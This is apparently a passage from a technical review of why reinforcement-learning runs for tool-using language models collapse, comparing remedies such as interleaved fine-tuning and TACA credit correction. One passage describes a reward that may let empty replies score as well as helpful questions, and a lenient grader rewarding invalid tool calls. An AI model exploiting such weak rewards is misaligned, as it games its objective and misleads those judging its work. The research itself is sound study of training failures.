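Early in training, the model kept tool calls and ordinary text separate. Later, fragments of markers appeared in its text, and eventually the nearly empty outputs became the most common. The plots show how often each class occurs, so they give only indirect evidence of how likely a marker is at a given position.

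Hao and colleagues don't trace which updates raised these probabilities. The reward may have contributed, because it checks calls and system states but not the wording of replies. When a detail is missing, the model should call no tool and ask the user for it. An empty message also calls no tool, so it might earn the same reward as a helpful question. Wu and colleagues found a similar weakness in search agents, where excluding one formatting marker from the loss was enough to let a training run finish.

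### Whether the skill survives

Hao and colleagues tested the collapsed model on ACEBench, a benchmark with unfamiliar tools, to find out what the model could still do. It scored 0 in the training format, compared with 31.6 percent for the original model. In ACEBench's own format, it scored 24.75 percent, close to the original model's 26.0.

This is good evidence that much of the damage was specific to one format. But it shows only that skills from before the training survived, since the trained model didn't score higher than the original in either format. Both models scored 0 on the multi-turn tasks in ACEBench's own format, so the test can't show whether the ability to use several tools in sequence survived.

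Hao and colleagues' explanation also can't account for every collapse. Xue and colleagues didn't use the special formatting tokens of chat models, yet their runs still collapsed. The end-of-sequence token could have become too probable in those runs, but that wouldn't explain long stretches of nonsense.

### Improbable when sampled, too probable later

A fully collapsed policy can have very small gradients. For a marker with a probability of 0.999, the probability-dependent factor in the SimpleTIR formula is at most 0.0014. Once every attempt ends in the same empty message, all the advantages are also zero.

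The rise to that point could be more unstable. Suppose the policy samples the end-of-message marker mid-sentence with a probability of 0.002, and the attempt fails. If later updates on the same batch raise that probability to 0.2, the importance ratio is 100, which ordinary clipping doesn't limit in a failed attempt. Hao and colleagues used batches of 60 and mini-batches of 20, so the policy could change within a batch, but a hundredfold rise would be unusually fast.

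Drift after tool output could also come first. An error message may disrupt the policy's output and make it stop early more often, and later updates might then reinforce early stopping. Both failures can occur in one run, but we can't tell from these experiments whether they did, because Hao and colleagues plot reward and divergence from the reference model, not gradient norms, and no experiment varies the tool output.

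Attempts can end prematurely even before any tool has returned output. In *CacheRL* (2026), 42 percent of training attempts made no tool call in the first step. These attempts ended after a median of 39 tokens, while successful calls took a median of 134. Forcing the model to write at least 150 tokens in the first step reduced the share without a call to 13 percent. Applying the minimum to every step made the agent overuse tools, taking 4.2 turns per task instead of the expected 3.2.

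Such endings would count as void turns, although no tool output could have caused them.

### Adding supervised fine-tuning

Hao and colleagues tried several ways of adding correct examples to the training:

- **Fine-tuning first.** The model imitates correct solutions before reinforcement learning starts.
- **Reference solutions in the group.** For each task, the trainer compares seven of the model's attempts with one correct solution and updates on all eight.
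- **Hints.** The model writes two of its eight attempts with a hint in the prompt, and the trainer removes the hint before the update.
- **Interleaved fine-tuning.** Between rounds of reinforcement learning, the model imitates correct solutions to tasks on which all its attempts failed.
- **Interleaved fine-tuning with reflections.** GPT-5-mini also comments on the model's attempts, and the model trains on these comments.

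Interleaving imitation with reinforcement learning helps when every attempt at a task fails, because GRPO alone provides no learning signal in that case. For the Qwen2.5 model, the rounds of reinforcement learning grew from 50 to 100 to 150 steps, so the model gradually relied less on imitation.

The table gives scores in percent at the end of training. The ACEBench scores are for the Qwen2.5 model only.

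| Training | BFCL-V3, Qwen2.5-1.5B | BFCL-V3, Qwen3-1.7B | ACEBench, training format | ACEBench, its own format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.50 | 12.50 | 31.6 | 26.00 |
| GRPO alone | 0.00 | 1.50 | 0.0 | 24.75 |
| Fine-tuning alone | 16.75 | 20.00 | 24.1 | 0.00 |
| Fine-tuning, then GRPO | 17.25 | 0.00 | 6.5 | 0.00 |
| Reference solutions in the group | 1.50 | 0.00 | 23.2 | 25.75 |
| Hints | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.0 | 22.50 |
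| Interleaved fine-tuning | 20.00 | 23.25 | 21.6 | 8.75 |
| Interleaved, with reflections | 25.75 | 19.50 | 25.8 | 12.00 |

Interleaving gave the best BFCL-V3 scores for both models. Fine-tuning alone reached 16.75 and 20.00 percent, so much of the gain came from imitation. Interleaved fine-tuning without reflections added 3.25 points for each model. Reflections raised the Qwen2.5 model's score further but lowered the Qwen3 model's score.

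However, both interleaved versions depended strongly on the training format. In ACEBench's own format, they did much worse than the collapsed GRPO model. Fine-tuning seems to have kept the tool calls intact partly by tying the model to one way of writing them.

Hints and reference solutions add text to the loss that the policy might rarely have written itself. With them, divergence from the reference model rose much further than in ordinary GRPO, and Hao and colleagues attribute this to the text's different origin. That fits the idea that improbable tokens destabilise training. But ordinary GRPO also ended near zero, so the final scores don't show that the added text made matters worse.

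Fine-tuning before GRPO stabilised the Qwen2.5 model, while the Qwen3 model improved at first and then collapsed. Hao and colleagues attribute the collapse to an empty thinking block that the software placed before each action during reinforcement learning but that was absent from the fine-tuning examples. Their comparison of rewards with and without the block supports this explanation. This comparison is the closest their work comes to testing unfamiliar inserted text, although the text didn't come from a tool.

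They also suggest that stable training may require larger learning rates than usual, but *Beyond Precision* recommends smaller updates to limit the training-inference mismatch. Their evidence comes largely from supervised stages, so it offers little guidance on how large a GRPO update can safely be.

### Malformed calls in a larger model

The same kind of failure can affect much larger models. In *Maco-RL*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 on several kinds of task at once, including code repair and office work. The reward on office tasks collapsed repeatedly, which they attribute to a language model grader that was too lenient towards invalid tool calls.

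They tightened the checks on execution, shortened the attempts, and ended any attempt with a reward of zero at its first malformed call. Training then stayed stable from step 170 to step 270. They made these changes together, so it isn't clear which ones mattered. Unlike the void-turn filter, a reward of zero keeps malformed attempts in the loss, so training on malformed text doesn't always lead to collapse.

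In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues started two runs from the same checkpoint with the same four kinds of task. One run mixed the tasks in every update and remained stable. The other trained on one kind at a time. Its entropy peaked at step 16 and then dropped, and its reward on office tasks reached zero at step 25, alongside tool-use failures. The researchers suspect that three updates on other tasks moved the policy too far from the version that had generated the office attempts. Both runs used the same tools, so unfamiliar tool output alone can't explain why only one collapsed.

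### When penalties on tool calls outweigh rewards

Tool calls can also get worse without such a breakdown in format. GRPO penalises sound steps in attempts that fail, a problem that Xue and colleagues saw in early turns and that later work measured in searches. *When Credit Turns Against Tools*, from November 2026, starts from this problem and works out when penalties outweigh rewards across all tool calls.

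It first documents a decline in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, trained on mathematics with a Python interpreter. Accuracy peaked at 38.95 percent at step 200 and fell to 26.64 percent by step 500, below the 35 percent of a reference model without tools. From the first 200 steps to the last 300, the share of attempts that used a tool rose from 67.8 to 72.1 percent, but the share of calls that ran successfully fell from 69.4 to 48.4 percent.

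The trainer in this run counted an attempt's reward once for every turn when it computed the group's mean and standard deviation. With right-or-wrong rewards, the total credit for tool calls, meaning the sum of the advantages of their tokens divided by the number of tokens in the group, is

$$C_{\text{tool}}=\frac{M\sigma}{N}\left(\bar m^{+}-\bar m^{-}\right)$$

Here $M$ is the number of turns in the group, $N$ is the number of tokens the policy wrote, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. $\bar m^{+}$ and $\bar m^{-}$ are the average numbers of tool-call tokens per turn in correct and wrong attempts. The total is negative whenever wrong attempts contain more tool-call tokens per turn than correct ones, even if most attempts succeed.

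Suppose four correct attempts each make one tool call before answering, and four wrong attempts each make two. Each call is 100 tokens long. The advantages are +1.22 for correct attempts and −0.82 for wrong ones. Summed over tool-call tokens, the advantages total +490 for the 400 tokens in correct attempts and −653 for the 800 in wrong attempts.

Crashed programs add to this imbalance. The declining model made another tool call 89.4 percent of the time after its first program failed, compared with 11.9 percent after it succeeded. It also wrote a median of 2,048 further tokens after a failure and 107 after a success. An error message can therefore lead to more penalised text even if the message itself is quite predictable to the policy. Harder problems probably cause some of this difference.

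Longer failures also count for more if the trainer averages over all tokens in the batch. The total credit for tool calls was negative in 80.8 percent of the batches. Giving every attempt the same weight would have reduced that share to 8.2 percent. These figures come from a recalculation on the same batches, so they don't show whether equal weights would have prevented the decline.

A penalty that is the same whichever token the policy chooses has no systematic direction, because the gradient of the log probability averages to zero over freshly sampled tokens. A negative total therefore doesn't by itself mean that the policy learns to avoid tools, and in the declining run tool use rose a little. The drop in successful calls fits the explanation better, since repeated penalties on sound programs could make the policy's code less reliable.

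### Correcting the credit

The proposed remedy, Transition-Aware Credit Assignment (TACA), has three parts:

1. **Advantage Projection.** If the average advantage of the tool-call tokens for a question is negative, the trainer adds the same amount to each of them until the average is zero. In the example, it adds 0.14, so calls in wrong attempts still receive −0.68.
2. **Decision Contrast.** The trainer compares the average reward of attempts that used a tool with that of direct answers to the same question. It then favours the markers that open the more successful kind of response.
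3. **Supervised Replay.** The trainer stores tool calls from correct attempts and later trains the policy to reproduce them in their original contexts.

The comparison in Decision Contrast is

$$U=\frac{n}{n+\eta}\left(\bar R_{\text{tool}}-\bar R_{\text{direct}}\right)$$

where $n$ is the size of the smaller group and $\eta$ reduces the correction when that group is small. If three of five attempts with tools and one of three direct answers are correct, the difference is 0.27. With $\eta=1$, $U$ is 0.2. The trainer adds a multiple of $U$ to the advantage of markers that open a tool call and subtracts it from that of markers that open a direct answer.

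Supervised Replay resembles Hao and colleagues' interleaved fine-tuning, but it uses the policy's own successful calls, so it needs no reference solutions.

The main experiments trained four instruction-tuned models on mathematics. The table gives average accuracy in percent on six benchmarks.

| Model | GRPO without tools | Multi-turn GRPO | SimpleTIR filter | TACA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28.33 | 28.63 | 27.47 | 33.24 |
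| Qwen2.5-3B | 36.37 | 39.90 | 39.67 | 43.51 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Not reported | 42.59 | Not reported | 45.97 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Not reported | 13.61 | Not reported | 15.17 |

Removing any one part of TACA lowered the smallest Qwen model's average by 2.7 to 3.0 points, so no single part accounts for the gain. TACA also raised that model's score on programming tasks from 41.98 to 53.70 and its WebShop success rate from 56.8 to 67.2 percent. All these results come from a single training seed, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

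The SimpleTIR filter did slightly worse on average than unfiltered multi-turn training, though it had a large lead in Xue and colleagues' own experiments. As with search agents, one reason may be that the filter leaves well-formed failures in the loss. These models were also already instruction-tuned, so they may have produced fewer void turns than the base models the filter was designed for. The comparison covers final accuracy, not whether or when each run collapsed.

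Incorrect tool results can also misplace credit, even when their wording is probable. *CacheRL* trains agents on stored tool results, which sometimes belong to a call with different arguments. A policy could then choose the right tool and sensible arguments, receive the wrong data, and be penalized for its answer. In such cases, *CacheRL* bases the reward mainly on the choice of tool and the structure of the reasoning.

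### Gradient explosion and loss of tool use

The extra weight of long failures is the result with the clearest bearing on gradient explosion. If one failed attempt has 10,000 tokens and seven others have 1,000 each, averaging over all tokens gives the long attempt 59 percent of the weight, while averaging within each attempt first gives it 12.5 percent. A long stretch of nonsense can therefore dominate an update even without an extreme importance ratio.

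According to *When Credit Turns Against Tools*, the code that Xue and colleagues released for SimpleTIR averages over all tokens, unlike their printed objective. If the published runs used that code, long corrupted attempts had more influence than the printed formula implies.

Control tokens could contribute to an explosion through rapidly rising importance ratios, but this is a conjecture without gradient norms from Hao and colleagues' runs. TACA's gains are even weaker evidence about explosion, because the paper shows no gradient norms and its mathematics experiments used dual-clip with a limit of 3, which removes the tokens with the largest ratios in failed attempts.

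The comparison between TACA and ReTool shows most clearly that a model can lose tool use without a collapse in reward. Over the first 100 steps on the smallest Qwen model, only 1.49 percent of attempts used a tool in the ReTool run, compared with 75.76 percent in the TACA run. Training accuracy rose in both runs and was nearly the same, at 49.17 percent with ReTool and 48.09 percent with TACA. The ReTool model had mostly learned to answer without the interpreter, which the reward curve alone wouldn't show.
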